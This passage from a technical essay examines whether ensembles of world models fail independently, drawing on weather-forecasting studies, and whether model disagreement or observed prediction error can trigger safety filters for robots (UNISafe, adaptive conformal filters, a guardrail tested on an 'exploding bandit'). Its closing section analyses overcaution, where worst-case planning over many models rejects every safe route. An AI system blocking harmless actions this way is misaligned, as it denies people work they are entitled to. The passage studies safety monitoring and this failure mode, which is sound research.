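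Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The specification did not cause these mistakes, and neither did being taught together, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all occurred at both universities. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong.

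People who model a street probably find the same parts hard, too. Everyone includes friction and stopping distance, but ice, oil and fallen cables are easy to forget and hard to measure. It would also be difficult to show that separate street models fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

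Language models have made it easy to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with these extra versions. If one language model writes every version, the versions share a closer origin than the students' programs did, so there is little reason to assume they will fail independently.

### When another model adds little

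For models that predict a number, there is a simple formula for the benefit of averaging. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

More models shrink only the second term. The table gives the variance of the average when σ² = 1.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
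|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |

When the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, a hundred models are slightly worse than two independent ones, and going from ten models to a hundred brings almost no improvement. The designer would do better to look for a second model whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

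A record without incidents can give the wrong value of ρ. Suppose two models of the robot's stopping distance have unrelated errors of about 0.1 metres on dry roads, but both underestimate the distance by 1.7 metres on ice. If 1 trip in 1,000 is icy, the correlation between their errors is zero over dry trips and about 0.22 over all trips. Both models are wrong on every icy trip, but a designer who measured ρ over 3,000 dry trips would conclude that they fail independently.

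### Hurricanes missing from the training data

Weather forecasting is a good place to look for models that fail differently, because forecasters can check both physical and learned models against the actual weather. Physical models solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Learned models are neural networks, mostly trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

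Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the weather model FourCastNet on five versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version was complete, and another left out every sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. A third left out the same number of samples at random, to check whether having less data explained any difference. The last two left out the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. The researchers trained five networks on each version from different random starting values, 25 in all.

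One study trained some weather-forecasting networks on a full data set and others on data without strong cyclones, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. For each data set, five networks and 51 slightly different initial weather conditions gave 255 forecasts of Lee. With the full data, nearly all the forecasts had Lee's central pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5 (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). Without strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980. Nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were wrong, and the networks that produced them predicted ordinary weather about as well as those trained on the full data.

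Different random starting values therefore gave no protection, and more varied initialisation would not help a robot's ensemble either. Different training data did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones from one basin still predicted that the test storms there would intensify, evidently because they had learned from examples in other basins. For 3 of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Deep low-pressure storms from outside the tropics remained in every training set but did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to their different physical mechanism.

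This suggests that records from an icy town would be useful to the robot even if the town's streets looked different. Records of crashes on loose gravel might not be useful, although gravel and ice both give poor grip.

### Errors that learned models share

The five FourCastNet networks in each group had the same design. Learned models from different developers might vary more. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and found only a handful on record-breaking events. In the most comprehensive of these, Zhang and colleagues looked for places where the weather went beyond anything in the models' training period. For 2020 alone, they found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

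The learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat the main physical model of ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, across all forecasts. But for record-breaking weather, the physical model beat all three at nearly every forecast range. The learned models generally predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be.

The training objective probably explains part of this. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a record 45 °C tomorrow and a 70 per cent chance of 39 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 40.8 °C, even if it represents both possibilities perfectly. Any number of models trained this way would miss the record. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the physical model forecasts records much more often, but that all the models contain similar information. Their ranking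 depends largely on how heavily a score penalises misses and false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a method designed for fair comparison and finds learned models more informative than physical ones in most settings, even at record thresholds.

A different training objective can bring out information that is already there. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested learned models that forecast probabilities. These beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on record heat in every region and at every forecast range considered, and missed fewer records. Learned models therefore do not always fail on unprecedented weather.

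Errors in the training data may be harder to get rid of. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned models, GenCast and FGN, on tropical cyclones from 2025. GenCast generates forecasts by diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a weather map. FGN combines four separately trained networks and has a different training objective. Yet both underestimated peak winds by similar amounts at short and medium range, while the bias of ECMWF's physical ensemble stayed below 10 per cent.

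Both learned models were trained first on ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds, and then on ECMWF's operational data. Chalumeau and colleagues think ERA5 still influences the models, though their comparison does not isolate its effect. Shared data cannot be the whole explanation, because versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5 had different wind biases for roughly the first six days of a forecast.

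Models can also all lack the same variable. During South Asia's humid heatwave of 2023, learned models underestimated the worst heat danger over Bangladesh, and none of them predicted surface humidity directly.

### Combining physical and learned forecasts

Physical and learned models often have different strengths. In the 2025 cyclone test, FGN forecast a storm's position better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared, but it was worse on peak winds. In a study of the western United States that Messori and colleagues describe, learned models beat physical ones on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physical models predicted reasonably well. Someone who looked only at the average score would miss this, just as someone who evaluated model A that way would miss the ice.

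Sometimes the models err in opposite directions. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather underestimates the strength of certain low-level winds and ECMWF's model overestimates it, so Li and Du (2026) could improve the forecast by combining the two. If one model is 3 metres per second too low and the other 3 too high, their average is correct, whereas averaging copies of either model would leave its error unchanged.

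Forecasters can also combine the models more closely. Su and colleagues (2026) steered the large-scale flow in a Chinese physical model towards FuXi's forecast. The combination kept the physical model's skill at predicting the intensity of rain and cyclones, and gained FuXi's skill at predicting cyclone tracks. For the July 2023 floods in North China, Xu and colleagues used Pangu-Weather's forecasts as boundary data for a regional physical model. The regional model gave useful warnings of 400 millimetres of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when its boundary data came from a global physical model.

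Messori and colleagues conclude that such hybrids give some of the largest and most consistent gains for extremes, but they warn that skill can fall in unusual conditions. Most of these studies compare the hybrid only with a physical model, so they don't show that hybrids always beat the best learned model.

When a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, the temperature fell by 13.8 °C in 10 seconds. Operational physical models' forecasts three to four days ahead had the front moving too slowly. A simulation with 600-metre resolution reproduced the front's structure better but still moved it too slowly. Learned models timed the front better but did not reproduce the sudden drop. The physical models therefore shared a timing error despite the finer resolution of the simulation, while the learned models had nearly the opposite strengths.

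Even physical and learned models can fail together. In one comparison over China, all the models underestimated the most intense rain, including ECMWF's physical model. The two kinds are also not fully independent. The learned models train on ERA5 data, which a physical model helped to produce. Both kinds may also start a forecast from the same estimate of the present weather, so if that estimate misses a developing storm, both start with the same error.

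### Which differences reduce shared failure

Models that differ in complexity don't necessarily fail in different ways. A neural network with a billion weights, trained only on the robot's summer trips, would be far more complex than model A, but its training data would still contain no examples of ice. Model B covers ice by adding just one mechanism to A.

The evidence is strongest for different data, because Sun and colleagues changed the training data while keeping the design fixed. For a learned model, this means adding data from places or conditions where the hazard has occurred and works in the same way, not collecting another 3,000 trips from the same summer.

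Different inputs should also help. Two models that receive only camera images cannot distinguish a wet road from an icy one if the images are identical, however the models work internally. A thermometer gives C a chance to tell the roads apart. The weather studies provide less evidence about inputs than about data, although the missing humidity in South Asia is a suggestive example.

A model with a different structure is most useful when it adds knowledge that the training data lack. The physical relation between grip and stopping distance still applies at a grip the robot has never experienced, whereas a network fitted to dry roads has to extrapolate. This is the best reason to keep a physical model alongside a learned one, even if the learned one scores better on ordinary trips. Two neural networks with different architectures are a weaker combination if they learned from the same data.

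Changing the training objective helps if a model represents the hazard but averages it out of its forecast. It will not help if the hazard is missing from both the data and the model's structure. Changing only the random starting values helps least, and in the hurricane experiment it had no effect.

The designer can test a set of models the way Sun and colleagues tested FourCastNet. The designer would withhold every example of a known hazard, such as wet leaves, refit the learned models, and check which models still predict the skids. Any model that passes has a source of information other than the withheld examples, and is a better candidate for the set than another copy of a model that fails.

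## Whether disagreement between models warns of a hazard

A robot with several world models can compare their predictions before it moves. If one model predicts a stop in 34 centimetres and another predicts a slide of 2 metres, the robot can slow down without knowing which is right. Disagreement can therefore warn of hazards that have never occurred, without anyone having to list them in advance. But models that omit the same hazard may all make the same wrong prediction, in which case the robot gets no warning.

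### How to measure disagreement

The simplest measure is the variance of the predictions. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, train K small networks alongside a world model and compute

u(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖².

Here fₖ(s, a) is the k-th network's prediction of what follows action a in state s, f̄(s, a) is the average prediction, and the double bars stand for distance. If five networks predict stopping distances of 0.33, 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.35 metres, the disagreement is 0.00005 square metres. If a dry-road model predicts 0.34 metres and an ice model predicts 2.04, the disagreement is about 1.4 square metres, nearly 30,000 times as large.

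When each network predicts a whole probability distribution, a designer can also separate lack of knowledge from chance. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

disagreement = H(average of the K distributions) − average of H over the K distributions.

H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If five networks predict the same wide bell curve, the disagreement is zero, because all five predictions contain the same randomness. If they predict five equally wide curves that do not overlap, the disagreement is log 5, or about 1.6.

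Many world models for robots predict a latent state instead of a position. A latent state is a list of numbers into which a network compresses the camera images. Disagreement between models is then a distance between these lists, which need not correspond to a distance in metres.

### Penalties and exploration

Designers often use disagreement to stop an agent from exploiting errors in its model. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) lists several such methods. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, so plans that rely on uncertain predictions score lower. MOReL ends a rollout in a heavily penalised state once it leaves the region where the model is reliable.

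Cutting rollouts short can also save computing time. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) train a world model of a four-legged robot on the model's own rollouts, stopping each one when five prediction heads disagree too much. Rollouts start short and lengthen during training as disagreement falls. This took about 72 per cent less rollout computation than always running 32 steps, and the model had a lower average error on 160-step forecasts.

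An agent can also seek out disagreement in order to learn. Liu, Peng and colleagues add a bonus proportional to u to the agent's ordinary reward at each step. A known weakness of rewarding prediction error instead is that an agent watching television static would collect the bonus forever, because it can never predict the next picture. Disagreement in an ensemble fades in this case, because the members all settle on the same average picture.

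The same method uses disagreement to discard bad rollouts. It flags a step if u is well above its usual level for that stage of a rollout, and drops the rollout if it flags too many steps. A brief rise is acceptable because the agent is supposed to explore. In a simulated highway task, the agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the standard method it builds on. But its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449. The bonus may not be the cause, since two other modified versions of DreamerV3 had similar crash figures. Still, the result shows that using disagreement to earn more reward does not necessarily make driving safer.

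### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues use disagreement to trigger a safety filter. Their system, UNISafe, extends an earlier filter called LatentSafe, which learns a safety value for every latent state z:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

The margin ℓ(z) comes from a classifier the researchers train on labelled accidents, and is negative in a failure. The world model predicts z′, the next state after action a. V(z) is therefore the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe. When V(z′) is at or below a small threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with the safest one it has found.

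The weakness is that z′ comes from the world model. In one simulation, Seo and colleagues had a car drive towards a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. As soon as the imagined car entered the area, the model moved it to a safe place elsewhere, so nothing triggered the filter.

UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions as failures in their own right. It replaces the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

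where u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin turns negative whenever u exceeds ε, and a single such step is enough to make the whole imagined future count as unsafe. UNISafe measures disagreement about the step from one state to the next, because the state at the end of a false prediction can look perfectly ordinary.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

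The robot stops for harmless things if ε is too low and misses real dangers if it is too high. Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction, a three-step method that turns a sample of past scores into a limit with a known error rate.

1. Set aside N runs under familiar conditions and keep them out of training.
2. For each run, find the level that disagreement exceeds on only 5 per cent of the steps. This level is the run's score.
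3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. This score becomes ε.

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the N old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, ε is the 96th smallest score. The new run's score exceeds ε only if it is among the five highest of the 101, which has a probability just under 5 per cent.

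The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar runs, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. Calibrating ε on the delivery robot's summer trips shows how often the alarm will interrupt another summer trip, but not how often it will miss ice.

Missed hazards therefore have to be measured by experiment, and UNISafe did well in several experiments. In the car simulation, with no failures in the training data, its safety values separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for safe and unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced it to 71 per cent and lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced it to 90 per cent, so calibrating the threshold was useful. In another version of the simulation, 181 runs began with the car pointing at an obstacle it could still avoid. The car stayed safe in 82 per cent of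 these runs with UNISafe and in 63 per cent with LatentSafe.

A harder simulation required a robot arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| LatentSafe | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| UNISafe with plain variance as the measure | 18% | 28% | 54% |

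Plain variance gave slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. The authors attribute this to variance not separating randomness from lack of knowledge. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga, when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had previously brought the tower down. If even the safest action led to high disagreement, the robot could stop and ask for help. It kept going when a block changed colour but stopped when the images differed greatly from its training data.

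Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation can still produce a wrong prediction. They also assume that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation, which excludes many of the hazards a delivery robot faces.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's uncertainty can reveal physical changes too. The researchers trained a single probabilistic world model on successful runs of Push-T, a simulation in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. The spread of the model's predictions was generally higher when they recoloured the block, halved its friction or removed friction entirely. On recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, an alarm based on this spread classified 92.0 per cent of runs correctly, compared with 87.9 per cent for one based on observed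 prediction error. There were only 16 test runs, so this is weak evidence that the first alarm is better. The spread of one model's predictions also differs from disagreement between several models.

### A slippery floor that lowered disagreement

Khan and Šiljak tested disagreement directly on changes in physics, also with Push-T. They used DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder, which is a network that turns each image into a list of features and is not trained further. A predictor takes the features of the last three frames, the disc's position and velocity, and the next action, and predicts the features of the next frame. They trained three predictors with the same design, each on a different sample of 4,000 episodes.

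An error in features has no obvious physical size. Khan and Šiljak therefore trained a separate small network, called a probe, to read the block's position from the features. They could then measure physical error as the distance in pixels between the predicted position and the true one in the simulator.

They ran 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting point and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The predictors predicted one step ahead from the last three real frames, so their inputs could include evidence of the change. The table gives each quantity after the change as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

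| Change | Physical error | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| High friction between disc and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unexpected 80-pixel shove, as it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

Disagreement could not reflect the shove when it happened, because the models' input did not yet include the frame showing the shove. Two steps later the input included that frame, and disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level.

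Disagreement caught fewer hazards here than an alarm going off at random on 5 per cent of runs would have. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5 per cent of unchanged runs, it flagged 2 per cent of runs on the slippery floor and 3 per cent after the shove. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times the normal level, came from a change in the lighting that had no effect on the physics. If the delivery robot relied on this alarm, it would be more likely to slow down at sunset than on ice.

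Under familiar conditions, disagreement between models did tend to rise with physical error. Khan and Šiljak measured the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if sorting the cases by disagreement also sorts them by error and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For predictions one step ahead, the correlation was 0.56. It fell to 0.41 after they controlled for how far the block moved, so the block's movement explained only part of it.

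But planners look further than one step ahead, and the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.22 by step 15 of a rollout. Both grow with the length of a rollout, so pooling all the steps makes the relationship look stronger than it is. The number of elapsed steps predicted the ranking of the pooled errors as well as disagreement did. When the researchers gave the models unfamiliar sequences of actions, physical error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as usual, while disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

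### Why the predictors agreed

The encoder might not have recorded the change, or the predictors might not have used it. Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell the slippery floor from the normal one using the same three frames of features. Given one example from each floor, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The features therefore contained at least some evidence of the change.

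They then replaced the two older frames given to the predictors with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of how the block had been moving. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3 per cent. For the original DINO-WM predictor, which its developers had trained for much longer, the error was slightly lower without the motion. Replacing the older frames with frames from a different rollout raised the error by 6 to 65 per cent. The predictors evidently used the contents of the older frames but not the movement between them.

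In the training data, the floor was always the same, and the block moved only while the disc was pushing it. The current frame and the next action were nearly enough to predict the next frame, so learning from past motion would have reduced the training error only slightly. On a slippery floor, past motion is the main sign that the block will keep sliding, but all three predictors ignored it in the same way, so their predictions agreed.

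Khan and Šiljak also describe the result in terms of covariate shift, in which the inputs become unfamiliar, and concept shift, in which the inputs look ordinary but lead to different outcomes. An ensemble's disagreement mostly measures whether an input is unusual, so it can rise under new lighting and still fail to rise when friction changes. UNISafe's successes fit this account fairly well, since most of its tests involved places or actions that were rare or missing in the training data.

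Ward and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because they altered friction in the same task and found that uncertainty rose. Their model had a different design, and they scored each run by its highest smoothed uncertainty, whereas Khan and Šiljak compared matched steps. Changing the friction also made Ward and colleagues' runs fail, so some of the rise may have come from unfamiliar positions later in the run rather than from the friction itself.

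The experiment was limited to one task and one world model, and its three predictors received only about 5 per cent of the original predictor's training steps. Better training would change the level of disagreement and so the rate of alarms. The probe's own error was 4.8 pixels, compared with a typical block error of 7.9, but correcting for it increased the effect of the slippery floor to 3.04 times. The simulator also had no randomness. The explanation does not depend on the weak ensemble, however, because the original predictor ignored motion too.

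Khan and Šiljak argue, but did not test, that a more varied ensemble would not have helped, because comparing predictions cannot recover information that none of the predictors use. They do not claim that MOPO, MOReL and similar methods fail, since several of these work with measured positions instead of image features.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement can also fade during a long rollout while the error keeps growing. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using the recurrent state-space model, the design behind DreamerV3 and its predecessors. They trained the model on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, along with five more networks to measure disagreement. They then used the model to predict 50 steps and ran the same actions in the simulator.

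When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level of rollouts from familiar states, where it stayed low throughout. In both cases, the gap between the imagined and true body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, meaning that the imagined states drift towards regions familiar from training, whether or not the real system would go there. The networks make similar predictions in those regions, so their disagreement no longer indicates how large the rollout's error is.

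The rollouts also predicted too much reward, probably because the familiar states often came from successful behaviour. This is a problem for a planner because a plan that goes wrong early in reality can end in a familiar, rewarding state in the model, with very little disagreement at the end.

A filter that records the highest disagreement along the rollout, as UNISafe's value function does, could still react to an unfamiliar start. It would not catch a rollout that starts in a familiar state and gradually goes wrong without a rise in disagreement.

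Models that work directly with measured quantities such as joint angles seem to behave differently. In one example from Berger and colleagues, such a model's predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar start and its disagreement stayed high, as a warning should. They describe their analysis of the attractor as qualitative. Khan and Šiljak did not find the same drift in DINO-WM, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. However, disagreement still became a poor guide to which predictions were worst, so one-step tests of it may not apply to a long plan.

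### A filter that uses observed prediction error

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, base their filter on observed prediction error, the gap between what a model predicted and what then happened. Their method starts from one world model and a safety value V like the one in LatentSafe, and the filter runs at every step.

1. It works out the current latent state from the new observation and measures its distance from the predicted state. This distance is the error eₜ.
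2. It uses the errors so far to set a radius q.
3. It predicts the next state under the proposed action and searches within distance q of that prediction for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. If that value is at or below a threshold, it replaces the action with a safer one.

This is a kind of worst-case planning in which the plausible set consists of states around one model's prediction instead of several models. The filter rarely intervenes while the model is accurate, because q is small, but q grows when the model has been wrong, and the filter then considers more possible outcomes. The researchers set an upper limit on q by conformal prediction on familiar runs, and the filter starts at that limit while it has few recorded prediction errors to work from.

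The radius follows adaptive conformal inference, a method for conditions that change over time. Let missₜ be 1 if eₜ exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

and the new radius is roughly the error that a share αₜ₊₁ of past errors exceeded. Here α is the target rate of misses and λ sets how fast the filter adapts. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, for example from 0.20 to 0.16, which moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01, so four of them cancel one miss.

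Without the upper limit on q, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ),

which is 17/T with these settings. This holds however the errors arise, even if the road changes halfway. But over 100 steps the share of misses could still be as high as 37 per cent, and even in the long run the filter accepts a miss on one step in five. A crash takes only one step. The bound shows that the radius keeps up with the errors on average, and Cao and Bansal accept that it does not guarantee safety.

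### The slippery car and the robot arm

Cao and Bansal's first experiment tests the kind of change that disagreement missed in Push-T. They trained a world model on 1,500 trips of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score did not differ noticeably between the inside and outside of the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The car also crashed with LatentSafe and with ACoFi, a filter that checks whether its safety values are consistent with one another. ACoFi failed because values learned from a wrong model can be consistent and still be wrong. The observed error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

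In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model had only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. The researchers then changed the model's time step or gave it delayed observations. Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its disagreement kept crossing the threshold and its filter kept taking over, so the arm often failed to finish. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. It left more tasks unfinished than before, because the task controller had never learned to resume after an interruption.

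UNISafe's alarm therefore went off too rarely for the car and too often for the arm. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's more complex movements made disagreement more likely. If so, a low rate of false alarms in one task is weak evidence of a low rate in another, and the designer has to calibrate and test the alarm for each task.

The hardware test used a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers collected recordings of 20 failures and 20 successes in each of three conditions and replayed each recording with four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

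- **Familiar throws.** Every filter rescued a significant number of the runs that would otherwise have failed.
- **A sudden, forceful throw.** UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, while LatentSafe and ACoFi largely failed. The violent action was unfamiliar, so disagreement detected it.
- **Observations delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second.** The new filter continued to rescue many runs. The best of the others rescued half as many. In the example the researchers examined closely, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold while the observed error was high.

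These results support using observed error as an alarm. However, testing on replays favours a cautious filter in one respect, because the recorded actions continue whatever the filter does. UNISafe therefore could not stall in the replays as it had in simulation.

### Warnings before and after an action

A robot can measure how much its models disagree before it acts, but it has to act to observe an error. When choosing between two streets, it can compare the models' predictions for both, whereas it can observe an error only on the street it takes.

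Suppose the delivery robot approaches a kerb at 2 metres per second and starts to brake 0.54 metres away, which would be enough on a dry road. After a tenth of a second, model A predicts a speed of 1.4 metres per second, but the road is icy and the actual speed is 1.9. The error is obvious, but the kerb is now 0.35 metres away and the robot needs another 1.8 metres to stop. If it had braked briefly 5 metres earlier, it would have had the same evidence with enough room left to stop.

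Observed error is therefore most useful for hazards with a harmless early stage. The car on the slippery surface had several steps between entering the zone and reaching the obstacle. A fallen power line may have no such stage. Deliberately testing grip can create an early stage where there would otherwise be none, but it takes time.

An observed error also does not show whether the model or the sensor is wrong. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues treat a large mismatch as a sign of a faulty sensor. With several sensors, their agent ignores the ones that conflict most with its world model. If it has only one, it can reject a badly corrupted image and rely on the model's prediction. This preserved performance in driving simulations where the researchers corrupted the sensors with noise, glare and delays.

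That response would be dangerous if the world had really changed. A robot whose wheel sensors detect a slip while its camera shows an ordinary road might discard the wheel reading as a fault. Cao and Bansal's response seems safer when the cause is unknown, because it makes the robot more cautious whether the world has changed or a sensor has failed. Their delayed observations amounted to a sensor fault, and the filter still helped.

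A designer can use both signals, because disagreement can stop the robot from trying an unfamiliar action, and observed error can make it more careful when familiar actions stop having their usual results. Using both also causes more false alarms. If each alarm goes off on 5 per cent of ordinary trips, the two together could interrupt up to 10 per cent.

### Disagreement between different kinds of model

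The experiments by Seo, Khan, Berger, Cao and their co-authors used ensembles of networks with the same design. They did not test disagreement in a set like A, B and C, so their success and failure rates do not apply directly to such a set.

If every model in a set omits a hazard, as A, B and C omit fallen power lines, the models will not disagree about it, however much they differ otherwise. This applies to any set of models, because they can disagree about a hazard only if at least one of them includes it.

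Khan and Šiljak explain that their predictors agreed because they all left out the same evidence. This also suggests that a mixed set should do better when its models use different information. Model C takes temperature as an input and model A does not, so on a freezing morning, before the robot moves, C can predict a slide while A predicts a normal stop. Adding a model with different inputs is closer to the change Khan and Šiljak recommend than adding another copy of the same network. This is a good reason to expect an improvement, but an experiment is still needed to test it.

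The choice of what to compare matters more in a mixed set. The ice patch adds almost nothing to the variance between A's and B's predictions, so an alarm based on variance would miss it among everyday differences in predicted speed or position. For rare hazards, the robot should instead compare its models' predicted losses, which differ by 100 units a trip between A and B.

Even then, the difference between A and B cannot show which trips are dangerous, because it is the same on every trip. Conformal calibration would make things worse. If the designer calibrated the threshold on 3,000 quiet trips along the fast route, every trip would show a disagreement of 100 units, so the method would treat that level as normal and the alarm would not sound for the hazard B represents. The difference between A and B is better used to choose the route, through averaging or worst-case planning. An alarm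 needs a model like C, whose predictions change with the conditions.

Calibration can also fail because models of different kinds often disagree about harmless things. A difference of 1.7 metres in stopping distance on ice stands out if A and C usually differ by less than 0.3 metres. But if C is badly tuned and the two often differ by 2 metres on dry roads, the threshold will be too high to detect the disagreement on ice. The designer should correct constant differences between the models before calibrating, so that the alarm responds to unusual disagreement.

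Observed error should also be more informative in a mixed set. When five copies of A mispredict a stop, their errors rise together, and the robot can tell only that something is wrong. If A is wrong by 1.7 metres and C by 0.1, the robot can shift posterior weight towards C for the next stop. Cao and Bansal's filter uses a single model, so it can become more cautious but cannot switch to a better prediction.

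Khan and Šiljak recommend checking, before relying on disagreement, that the models' inputs contain evidence of the change that matters. Their experiment shows that the designer should also check that the models use this evidence. For the delivery robot, the designer could take recorded trips on ice, or simulate some with C, and measure whether disagreement rises while the robot still has room to stop.

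## What caution over many models costs

An alarm that stops the robot on ice will also stop it on some dry roads, much as the simulated arm's filter kept interrupting its work. Keeping more models can make this worse if the robot plans for the worst case, because an extra model can lower a plan's worst predicted result but never raise it. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly predicting disaster from a particular safe plan, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with 10 models, 63 per cent with 100 and over 99 per cent with 500, so a robot with enough models would have a reason to reject every route.

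Averaging over models is less prone to overcaution because a mistaken model counts only in proportion to its weight. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem for their 2024 guardrail, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

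### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured what an agent loses by being cautious in a game with a bandit, a slot machine with ten levers, or arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and the agent can see which ones. Some features each add 1 to the arm's average reward and the others add nothing, and the agent has to work out which are which. Each pull also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

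The agent gets up to 25 pulls per episode, but if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about 4.1, the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. The most profitable arms are therefore the most likely to trigger an explosion, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

Each of the ten features either pays or does not, so there are 1,024 theories, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. Before each pull, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a limit. If it blocks all ten, the episode ends. The researchers compared four ways to make the estimate:

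- **Cheating.** The guardrail uses the true theory, which a real one could not know.
- **Averaging.** It averages over all the theories by posterior weight.
- **The α rule.** It takes the highest estimate among the theories that pass the α test for plausibility.
- **The product rule.** It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm.

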